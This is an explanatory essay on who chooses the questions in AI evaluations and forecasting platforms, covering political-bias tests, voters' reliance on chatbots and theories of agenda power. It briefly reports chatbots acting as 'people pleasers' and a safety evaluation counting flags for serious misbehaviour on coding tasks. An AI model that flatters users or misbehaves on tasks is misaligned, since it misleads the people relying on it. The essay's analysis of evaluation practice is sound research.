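# Who decides which questions AI evaluations and forecasting platforms ask

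## How a question gets into an AI evaluation or a forecasting platform

AI evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Forecasting platforms are websites where many people put probabilities on future events, including events in AI. Companies, governments and journalists treat the results of both as evidence about how capable and how dangerous AI is. A question produces a result only if somebody thinks of it, words it, approves it and pays for it. Political scientists call the ability to decide which issues come up for decision "agenda power", and the people who choose these questions have a version of it.

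### The main kinds of test and forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, describes it as a standardised test that typically consists of a dataset of prompts and a dataset of expected answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the designers crowdsourced graduate-level questions from many disciplines. Other researchers later found that about 30% of its biology and chemistry questions had wrong or unsupportable answers.

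A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous or harmful. It doesn't need an answer key. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol, the model it replaced. Developers gather such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI has kept adding to GPT-6 Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) since the release.

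In a forecasting tournament, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities on a set of questions about one theme. The website Metaculus runs these tournaments, often with a nonprofit or a government agency, and divides a prize pool according to performance. Every question needs resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding its answer. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050.

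A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies about a 30% chance.

### From a worry to a test

A question usually goes through six stages. Someone raises a concern. Someone operationalises it, which means turning it into a question with a definite way to score the answer. A gatekeeper, meaning any person, organisation or rule that could stop the question, lets it through. Someone pays for the work, someone publishes or withholds the result, and someone acts on it. The order varies, and a funder may well be involved before anyone has written a question.

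One example is the worry that people are coming to rely on AI for political judgement. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a voter can "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A month later, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

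Three separate worries are that a chatbot may give false information, that it may push voters towards one side, and that voters may stop weighing things up for themselves. The last is the hardest to notice, because every answer can be accurate and fair. It is also hard to report. Johnson knew that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser", but voters who have not noticed that they rely on a chatbot cannot tell a journalist about it.

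The best-documented attempt to turn political worries into a test is OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots). OpenAI began with a principle, that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Its staff took 100 topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting, and used five questions on each, running from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. They then read the models' answers and settled on five faults to penalise:

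- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason

A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% less biased than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, a figure kept low by the rarity of politically slanted queries.

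OpenAI started with US English and left out web search. Leaving out search seems important for elections, because Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models used it 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the midterms. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, is another weak point because it was also one of the models tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the model it scores, because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI did check its grader against reference answers.

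The larger problem is that all five faults are properties of text, so a chatbot could score a perfect zero even if a voter handed it the whole decision. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators confuse the quality they care about with the metric they use to measure it, and then can no longer judge whether the metric was a good choice.

Academics have come at the worry from the side of the advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 and had it pick a party for each. They scored the fit between a voter and a party *j* as

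congruence*ⱼ* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

where *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i* (from 1 to 11), *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position, and *wᵢ* is how much the voter cares (from 1 to 5). A voter at 9 on immigration who gives it the top weight of 5 loses 10 points with a party at 7. Zero is perfect agreement.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini picked a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. Just under 70% of its picks matched a conventional formula's, which was based on expert ratings of the parties. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the smaller parties Die Linke and BSW.

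The test covers taxes and spending, immigration, and climate. Atkinson and Saproza chose the survey because it recorded both respondents' positions on these three issues and how important they considered each one, so the survey's writers had in effect chosen the test's topics. Atkinson and Saproza note that voters have reasons well beyond three policies. None of the 6,022 respondents consulted Gemini, so the result concerns the quality of its advice and doesn't show how taking that advice would affect a voter. The form of the questions can matter as much as the topics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on real Swiss referendum questions as well as the usual abstract questionnaires, and found that a model's measured politics depended on which type of question was used.

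Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closest to the original worry. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their categories was users delegating moral and value judgements to the AI, and they found severe cases in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The category covers all value judgements, not just political ones.

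Sharma and colleagues say they chose a form of disempowerment they could feasibly study, and that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Someone who brings every political question to Claude for a year, one short chat at a time, could show no sign of disempowerment in such data. The researchers found no confirmed case of a user whose value judgements had actually become distorted, but they warn that such cases may still exist, because they could detect them only when users voiced regret in the same conversation.

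### Gatekeepers and money

Anthropic runs political tests before each model launch. In April 2026 it reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. On 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, the models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether models could run an influence campaign without human prompting.

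These tests mostly check a model against a rule the company already had, such as its usage policy or its commitment to political balance. A user who relies too heavily on fair answers breaks no rule, which may be why none of the election tests Anthropic described measures reliance. The company already had the idea, since Sharma and McCain both gave Anthropic as their affiliation on their study, which had appeared three months earlier.

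Customers can also get a question into an evaluation. In July 2025 the Trump administration signed an order that requires "ideological neutrality" of AI systems the government buys. OpenAI published its bias paper three months later, and an article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggested that the timing might not be a coincidence, though that is a guess based on the dates. Still, a company with government customers has a commercial reason to measure neutrality, and a similar reason to measure reliance is harder to see.

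On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators appointed by the site select and edit the proposals. A user worried that people are letting chatbots decide their votes would need to propose something like "Will a Pew survey before 2029 find that 20% of US adults have asked a chatbot whom to vote for?" The survey result would clearly settle that question, but it would count careful voters who wanted a second opinion along with those who had stopped thinking about their choice.

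Questions that a computer can put to a model are more likely to get funding. During the 2024 US campaign, a team of academics put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Following a few thousand voters for several years would take far longer and require chat records that the companies hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles to research on human autonomy: no agreed definition, limited access to real conversations, and very few long-term studies. Questions about slow effects are therefore likely to drop out at this stage, even if they are well worded.

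### Publication and use

Developers decide how much of their evaluations to publish. Anthropic released the dataset and method behind its even-handedness scores, while OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grader's instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that developers leave much of what they know from internal evaluations undisclosed, so a reader of a system card can't tell whether a missing test was never run or the company withheld its result. Published scores can also change. On September 22, more than two weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

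Developers then act on what the test measured. OpenAI built its bias evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. When NPR sought comment for its story about voters and chatbots, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), in which the company promises to monitor bias and keep answers politically neutral. Batista had warned about voters who gain confidence without learning, but OpenAI's reply was about neutrality. Developers also act on user ratings, which may favor the wrong behavior. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

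Who could have changed the course of the question depends on the setting. These are the usual arrangements:

| Stage | Company test | Academic benchmark | Government test | Volunteer forecasting site | Commercial market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the concern | Staff, customers, press | Researchers | Ministers, security agencies | Users, staff, partner organisations | Traders, exchange staff |
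| Operationalising it | Company researchers | The authors | Government scientists | The proposer, then moderators | Exchange staff |
| Gatekeeping | Safety and product managers | Funders, peer reviewers | Agency heads; the developer, if testers need an unreleased model | Moderators | The exchange and its regulator |
| Paying | The company | Grants, universities, sometimes companies | Taxpayers | Donors and partners; forecasters give their time | Traders, through fees |
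| Publishing | The company | The authors | The agency, within its agreement with the developer | The site | The exchange, as a live price |
| Acting | The company, regulators | Developers, other researchers | Developers, ministers, regulators | Partner organisations, readers | Traders, news media |

The company test stands out because one organisation can control every stage, from wording the questions to making the final decision. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's ongoing work with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations.

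### Releases and laws that depend on the results

Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), and the company released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models, "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and fitted its safeguards to each model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of a single model. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

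Legislators have begun to rely on the same tests. Carro and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions. That act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sometimes require developers to share information about their models' risks.

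## What it means to control an agenda

When AI releases and laws depend on test results, whoever picks the tests has some power over both. It is harder to prove who has that power in a given case, because the evidence would be questions that nobody asked. Political scientists faced the same difficulty from the late 1950s on, when they argued about who really governed American cities.

### Counting open decisions

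The sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had described small elites running the United States and a large Southern city, respectively. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither had checked the claim against actual decisions. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes the test Dahl proposed. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group, there must be a fair sample of important decisions on which it wanted something different from any other likely group, and it must regularly win those decisions.

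Dahl then studied New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961), and picked decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had made the proposal that was adopted, who had blocked someone else's proposal, and whose proposal had failed. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that politicians' need for votes kept the system open, and that almost any dissatisfied group would find someone to speak for it.

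A count like this can only include contests that took place. If many residents had wanted something that nobody dared to propose, Dahl would have had no winner or loser to record. He did not see this as much of a gap, because he thought a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a good part of the "political stratum", the minority of people who are active in politics. Lukes objects that Dahl looked at groups that had got into the system and never at groups that had tried and failed. Similarly, a safety ranking of AI developers based only on benchmark scores could be accurate and still leave out risks that no benchmark covers.

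Baldwin defends Dahl in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, pointing out that the critics attacked only one of six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and that Dahl had written about control of the agenda as early as 1953. Dahl's general definition was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, which includes getting B to keep quiet. Lukes later accepted that the definition was broad enough, so Baldwin thinks the dispute was always about how to measure power. The same seems true of AI tests. Few people would deny that choosing the questions is a kind of power, but it is hard to show who used it and when.

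### Issues that never reach a decision

E. E. Schattschneider, another political scientist, had supplied the critics' main idea a year before Dahl's book came out. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960) he wrote that organisation is "the mobilization of bias", and that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Any organisation has rules, members and habits that make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. A town meeting that accepts agenda items only from property owners will spend its time on their concerns, even if nobody there means to harm tenants.

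Schattschneider also thought that people fight over how many others get to join a fight. The winning side wants to keep the matter private, while the losing side wants to draw in onlookers. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a chapter on the book, also stresses that issues compete for space on a crowded agenda. Some omissions are therefore unavoidable, and an omission alone is weak evidence of anything.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the idea to criticize Dahl directly in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), which Baldwin reports was the most cited article the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. They agreed that A has power when A wins a decision that affects B. But they argued that A also has power when A builds up values and procedures that limit public debate to issues harmless to A.

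A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined non-decision-making more precisely in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. It occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, as a council does when it debates a smoke law and votes it down. It would be non-decision-making if nobody on the council mentioned smoke because everyone knew how the mill's managers would react.

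Bachrach and Baratz take their example from "Springdale", a small town that two sociologists had studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it customarily settled everything unanimously, and that most of its leaders had no professional training. Bachrach and Baratz accept that the administrators chose to stay silent. But nobody else had decided anything against them, and a researcher who read the minutes of every town meeting would have found no trace of their grievances.

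Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more narrowly than most people do, requiring a conflict of values, compliance, and a threatened penalty that explains the compliance. A trained soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries is responding to authority, not to the threat of being shot. Similarly, an evaluator who drops a proposed test because her manager's reasons persuade her is responding to authority or simply agreeing, but it is power if she drops the test because she expects to lose her budget.

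They also warned about anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have an excellent record and little power over Congress. Similarly, a company's approval of every safety test its researchers propose would show very little if the researchers had learned what not to propose.

In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz listed the points at which a demand for change can be stopped. People may suppress it before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the body that decides, or wreck it when officials carry out the decision. A proposed AI test can be stopped at much the same points, from a worry that nobody mentions to a result that nobody publishes. Bachrach and Baratz also called a non-decision a kind of decision, so that critics could not say it was invisible. But that definition leaves out cases like Springdale, where rules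 and expectations kept issues off the agenda. It is more useful to define a non-decision by its outcome, which is that nobody openly decides an issue because something kept it from being considered.

### When people never form the demand

Bachrach and Baratz said that a researcher who can find no conflict, open or hidden, has to presume that people agree with how things are. Lukes objected that a person can have power over others by shaping what they know, notice and want, so that no grievance forms. People may see no alternative to their situation, think it natural, or even value it. Lukes called this the third dimension of power, after winning decisions and keeping issues off the agenda.

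An observer could use this view of power to declare anybody a victim. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can then accuse the class of false consciousness whenever it disagrees. Lukes answers that people's real interests are whatever they would choose if they were free of the power in question. Observers can sometimes check this indirectly by watching what people do when that power weakens or they find a way to escape it. Lukes mentions the Czechs in 1968 and the mass conversions of India's Untouchables to religions that preached equality. The conversions suggest that many Untouchables had not truly accepted their place in the caste system. Lukes grants that such evidence is never conclusive.

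Lukes has also withdrawn part of his 1974 theory, which defined power as affecting people against their interests. In the 2005 edition, he calls that definition a mistake, because power can also serve people and because everyone has several interests that may conflict.

A voter who has come to rely on a chatbot without noticing is close to the kind of person Lukes had in mind. She has no complaint, so Bachrach and Baratz would have to presume that she is content. Lukes would not, but he would still have to show that somebody's action or failure to act kept her from noticing. Without that, she has an unmeasured problem for which nobody in particular is responsible.

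The best-known field study of this kind of silence is *Power and Powerlessness*, by the political sociologist John Gaventa (1982). Gaventa asked why people in the Clear Fork Valley, a poor, coal-rich part of Appalachia, so rarely challenged the company that owned most of the land. He argued that the effects of defeat accumulated, as people lost open fights, learned to expect defeat, stopped raising their complaints, and over time came to see their situation as something they could not change. Gaventa (2019) returned to the subject in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, after commentators had begun explaining the region's support for Donald Trump by cultural stereotypes. He argued that they were missing widespread resistance, past and present. Anyone who studies silence should probably take that as a warning that people who seem quiet may have been complaining where outsiders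 don't look.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length, comes closest to demonstrating that an issue stayed off an agenda because somebody had power. Crenson asked why many American cities had been slow to make air pollution a political issue. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities.

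Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary didn't act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it acted, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city.

According to Crenson, US Steel hardly had to do anything to keep people from raising the issue of pollution for years. Its reputation for power was enough, because people anticipated how the company would react. When campaigners approached its executives, the executives agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner regretted never having a fight, which might have got something done. The issue finally emerged largely because the federal or state government threatened to act, and even then the company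 influenced the content of the law without openly taking part.

Two cities can differ in many ways, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to do badly as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept silent about pollution. Strong parties also tended to hold the issue back, since clean air benefits everyone and a party can't reserve it for its supporters. Where industry had a strong reputation for power, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with that reputation. If the pattern held there, the party should have helped the issue, which leaves US Steel as the likelier cause of the delay.

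Crenson also found that one issue could displace another. Where people were concerned about business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air. Campaigners who got one subject onto the agenda could unintentionally push another off it.

Lukes finds the study convincing because it provides both a counterfactual and a mechanism, which any claim about hidden power needs. The counterfactual is a reason to think people would have acted differently without the power. Hardly anyone wants to breathe poison, and the people of East Chicago, who were much like those of Gary, did act against pollution. The mechanism in Gary was the company's reputation and its deliberate silence.

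Baldwin identifies a gap in Lukes's counterfactual, which twice assumes, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If Gary's steelworkers believed that it would, their silence may have been a choice between two things they wanted. The comparison with East Chicago only partly answers this objection. Its workers depended on steel too, but a city with several steel companies risks less by annoying one of them, so the choice may have been harder in Gary. Settling the question would require knowing what Gary's residents thought they would lose under a smoke law, and where that belief came from. If the company had encouraged them to expect layoffs, it was partly responsible for the trade-off.

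Another explanation for a city's silence is that polluted air itself reduces political participation. Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023) find this effect in *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S.*, because pollution threatens people's health and makes it harder for them to organise. This could help explain why both cities put up with the smoke for so long, but it can't easily explain the thirteen-year gap between them, since they were equally polluted.

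### The objection that non-events are endless

Polsby thought the whole approach unworkable because, for everything that happens, an infinite number of things do not, and somebody has to choose which non-events matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people wanted and did not get, and thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of catching those. But Polsby objected to an outsider picking the non-events without regard to what residents wanted, because that was likely to prejudice the results.

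Suppose a theory predicts that poor people will demand higher taxes on the rich, and they don't. Either somebody's power prevented it, or the theory was wrong about poor people. Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's defenders, saw no way to tell which. Geoffrey Debnam had no quarrel with studying hidden power, but in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) he complained that Bachrach and Baratz's approach merely encouraged an interest in the minutiae of politics.

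Bachrach and Baratz had already answered part of this in 1963. They said that nobody can see a non-decision, but a researcher can see the grievance and the rules and customs that stand in its way. The grievance may be in writing. Undark's *Undone Science* describes a coke plant on an island in the Ohio River, and newspaper records show that residents of Avalon, across the water, were complaining about its pollution by the early 1950s. Those complaints show that the residents wanted something done, without any need for a theory of false consciousness.

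Crenson's comparison is a better answer to Wolfinger's point than any grievance could be. If people in one city demand clean air and similar people next door do not, the theory that people want clean air looks sound, and the researcher can look for what differs between the cities. Lukes adds that the researcher has to state openly who would have done what if a particular person or company had behaved differently. An open conflict makes this counterfactual clear, since everyone can see what the loser wanted, but without one the researcher has to argue for it, and others can then check the argument. Lukes also notes that being unable to show power at work in a case does not prove there was none.

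Polsby's objection applies fully to AI tests. No benchmark measures whether chatbots make people worse at whistling, and a critic could list endless omissions like this and call each one suppressed. The critic can avoid this problem by counting omissions against a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose, such as the risks named in a law or those a company commits to monitoring in its safety framework. Coverage is the share of items on that list for which a set of tests has at least one relevant question. This method stops the critic from inventing omissions, though someone must still use judgement to choose the list and decide what counts as relevant.

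The other two replies also apply here. Two developers with similar models may differ in what they test, much as the two cities differed in what they regulated. Anyone who blames a company for a missing test can say who would have run it and what the company did or failed to do that prevented it.

### An argument in four premises

The case that some people control the agenda of AI testing and forecasting, at the expense of others, rests on four premises:

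1. The omissions are large, and they follow a pattern.
2. What is asked changes what developers build and release, and what governments regulate.
3. The pattern comes from control by identifiable parties.
4. The people exposed to the omitted risks cannot get them asked.

If all four hold, the people who choose the questions can keep a risk out of discussion while other people bear it, much as US Steel could in Gary.

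An argument that power shapes which questions get asked has to show a pattern in the gaps, because random gaps would suggest that the missing questions were simply overlooked. If there are many tests for harms that a computer can score in an afternoon and few for harms that build up over years, chance is a poor explanation. But that pattern alone is not good evidence of power, since differences in cost would produce it too.

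In Gary, the effect of silence was clear. The city passed no law for years, and the smoke continued. The link between leaving a risk out of AI tests and any resulting harm is less direct, because regulators might learn about the risk from journalists, courts or users, and a developer might fix a problem that it never measured. Formal models of agenda-setting show how someone who picks the options can steer a vote, but whether AI tests steer developers in a comparable way depends on what developers have done.

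The premise about control is the hardest to establish, because people often benefit from an omission they did nothing to bring about. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this "systematic luck". A company whose weaknesses happen to be hard to measure is lucky in this sense. To show that it has power, one would have to find something it did, deliberately left undone, or could have prevented by speaking up. Its reputation might be enough, as in Gary, but only if somebody held back because of it.

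Lukes argues that an actor can exercise power without knowing what it is doing, provided it could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine cannot excuse itself by saying that its scientists were unaware of the danger, because they could have discovered it. Cigarette companies had no such power over smokers' lives before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Under this rule, what AI developers could have learned by looking matters a great deal. A company cannot plead ignorance of a risk once its own researchers have published a study of it, as Anthropic's did with users who hand their judgement over to Claude.

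The last premise is Dahl's reassurance about New Haven, restated as a test. If worried people can propose questions, and gatekeepers take up such questions often enough, the system is open in the way Dahl described, and a missing question may only mean that few people cared about it. But a formal right to propose is not enough, since Springdale's school administrators were, as far as anyone knows, free to speak at any town meeting.

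### Other reasons for a missing question

Power is one explanation of an omission among several. There are five common rivals, and each of them leads one to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would point to power instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tests of other risks that cost as much are missing too | Someone offers the money or the staff, and the gatekeeper still refuses |
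| Ignorance | Nobody had raised the risk, and a test followed soon after somebody did | Staff, critics or published research had raised it, and no test followed |
| No valid measure | Independent researchers have tried to build one and failed | A workable measure exists, or the gatekeeper accepts equally weak measures of other risks |
| Dangerous information | The developer runs the test privately and shows the result to trusted outsiders | Nobody runs the test, or the secrecy also covers harmless results that would embarrass the developer |
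| A sound judgement of priority | A written ranking of risks came before the omission, and people with no stake in it agree | The ranking changes when a result would be awkward, or people who bear the risk object once they are informed |

The reasons a question goes unasked are harder to separate in practice than a table suggests. For example, a company that declines to share its chat records makes any long-term study of its users more expensive, but an outsider would see only that nobody could afford the study. When cost seems to be the obstacle, it is worth asking who could lower it and whether anyone has asked them to.

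A missing measure can have a similar history. Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that a community wants but nobody carries out. If no one funds work on a measure for ten years, a gatekeeper can then truthfully say that no valid measure exists. One way to test this reason is to see how the same gatekeeper treats imperfect measures elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, went ahead with its political bias test despite the weakness in its grader. Imperfect measurement is not a good reason for companies to hold back on other subjects, though they may have better ones.

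Danger is a reason for secrecy in fields such as biological weapons, where a detailed test could guide an attacker. But it mostly justifies limiting who sees the questions and answers, and rarely justifies skipping the test, because a developer that has never run it does not know how dangerous its model is. There may be exceptions where the experiment itself is hazardous, and a developer that claims one should be able to explain the hazard to a government scientist in confidence.

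Priority is probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Every test uses time and money that could have gone to another, and Baldwin faults Lukes for giving such opportunity costs almost no role. A safety team with room for ten tests and a list of forty risks will leave out thirty, however fair its members are. They may also sincerely believe in a ranking that happens to suit their employer, so asking them about their motives won't help much. It is more informative to check whether they wrote the ranking down in advance, whether they kept to it when it became inconvenient, and whether people elsewhere with different incentives arrived at a similar one. Bachrach and Baratz answered the complaint that their method required mind-reading by pointing out that courts routinely infer intent from behaviour.

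Two explanations can also be true at once. Suppose a test would cost more than anyone will pay and a manager would have vetoed it anyway, so either obstacle alone would have stopped it. Lukes would say that the manager exercised power in an "operative" sense, even though the veto made no difference to the result. That may be fair if the aim is to judge the manager. For people who want the test, it matters more that replacing the manager wouldn't help until somebody funds it.

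### When leaving a question out is legitimate

Showing that someone used agenda power does not show that they abused it. Somebody has to choose the questions, and most people would rather leave the details of a biology benchmark to biologists. Identifying abuse therefore requires a standard for which omissions are acceptable.

Dahl's critics had accused him of overlooking the agenda. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he made control of the agenda one of the criteria of a fully democratic process. Citizens must be able to choose which matters they decide themselves and which they delegate to experts or officials, and they must be able to take delegated matters back. If they no longer can, they have in Dahl's terms alienated their control, and the process is less democratic even if the experts choose well.

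Citizens can control the agenda of AI tests without voting on benchmark items. A legislature could leave the choice of safety tests to an agency or even to the developers, and the resulting omissions could be legitimate. But citizens or their representatives would need to know what the tests leave out and have a practical way to put a question back. An omission fails the first condition if nobody outside the company can discover it, and the second if outsiders know about it but can only complain.

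Whether the standard applies also depends on how people use the answers. Dahl's criterion is about binding public decisions. A company that tests a model purely to improve its product is not making one, and neither are volunteers who forecast AI progress for fun, so both may ask whatever interests them. Their choice of questions becomes a public matter when a regulator relies on the company's tests to decide whether a model is safe enough, or when a ministry bases its assessment of the risks on the forecasts.

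One remaining difficulty is deciding who the citizens are. A model released in California affects people in Kenya and Brazil who have no vote on what California requires. Dahl held that a democratic process should include the adults who are subject to its decisions, but no government represents all the users of a chatbot. The other difficulty is that the people exposed to a risk can be wrong about it. They may demand a test for an extremely rare harm while a serious one goes unexamined. Dahl would reply that citizens need a good opportunity to learn what is at stake before they decide, which is another of his criteria. But citizens learn about these risks partly from the tests themselves, so they would have trouble judging a risk that nobody has measured.

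## How the choice of questions changes verdicts and the work developers do

A missing question matters only if its answer would have changed something, such as which AI model looks best, which rules a developer has to follow, or what the developer's engineers work on next. Simple theoretical models show how each of these changes can happen. How often they happen is less certain, and the evidence is much better for rankings than for rules or engineering work.

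### Adding one test can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take three tests, each scored out of 100:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Admitting uncertainty | Average of first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 95 | 70 | 78.3 |

Every score is accurate, but A wins by 20 points with two tests and loses by 5 when the third is included. The result also depends on the weights. If the third test counts for a share *s* of the total, A scores 90 − 50*s* and B scores 70 + 25*s*, so B wins only when *s* is above about 27%. Someone who wanted A to win could keep the third test and add a second coding test with the same scores as the first. The third test's share would fall to 25%, and A would win by 77.5 to 76.25. Coverage would appear unchanged because the set would still have a question about uncertainty.

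The ranking of real models can change with the subjects tested. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by subject and ran 15 models on them. In 29.5% of pairs of models, the one that did better on science did worse on art and sports. General-purpose benchmarks mix subjects very differently. Questions from the humanities and social sciences make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, but more than half of MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. When the researchers drew 1,000-question tests using different mixtures, a model's accuracy in English varied by 3.4 percentage points on average. The models' broad order could stay the same despite this variation, but the top model on a test tailored to a legal chatbot was different from the top model on a general test.

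*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found similar reversals on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Rankings diverged sharply for data processing and mathematics, and were unstable for politically contested prompts. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) examined models that predict how values such as sales or temperatures change over time. It found that the choice of datasets could significantly distort a model's apparent performance, even as researchers reported results on more datasets.

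Some reversals are noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 leaderboards and found that several models shared the top statistical tier on 12 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, 13 of 173 models were in the top tier. When so many models are this close, a small change in the tasks can produce a new winner even if no one has hidden anything.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 without scores for MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. An innocent reason is that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. But the omission removes the comparison in which Indian models would look strongest, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer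 dropped a test because it was too easy or for strategic reasons.

A developer can also keep the tests the same and vary the model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." In the example above, the developer would use A for the first two tests and B for the third, then report 90, 90 and 95 as one model's scores, though no single model has all three.

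This doesn't seem to have made published scores generally misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once, and again from ten they had never reported. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for the reported benchmarks or reported scores strategically. Nineteen benchmarks may be too few to detect a modest effect, and the comparison measured capabilities, so it provides little evidence about safety. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a developer's model looks better than it is because a benchmark was left out.

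### Rules that only one side may propose

Choosing which proposals are considered can also determine how strict the rules are. Suppose a regulator and a developer are negotiating a testing agreement, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. The regulator wants 60, the developer wants 15, and if they don't agree, the existing rules keep strictness at 10. If only the developer may make a proposal, it proposes 15, and the regulator accepts because 15 is closer to 60 than 10 is.

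Both sides do better than they would have without a deal, and nobody has lied or made a threat. But the developer gets exactly what it wanted, because 60 never came up for decision.

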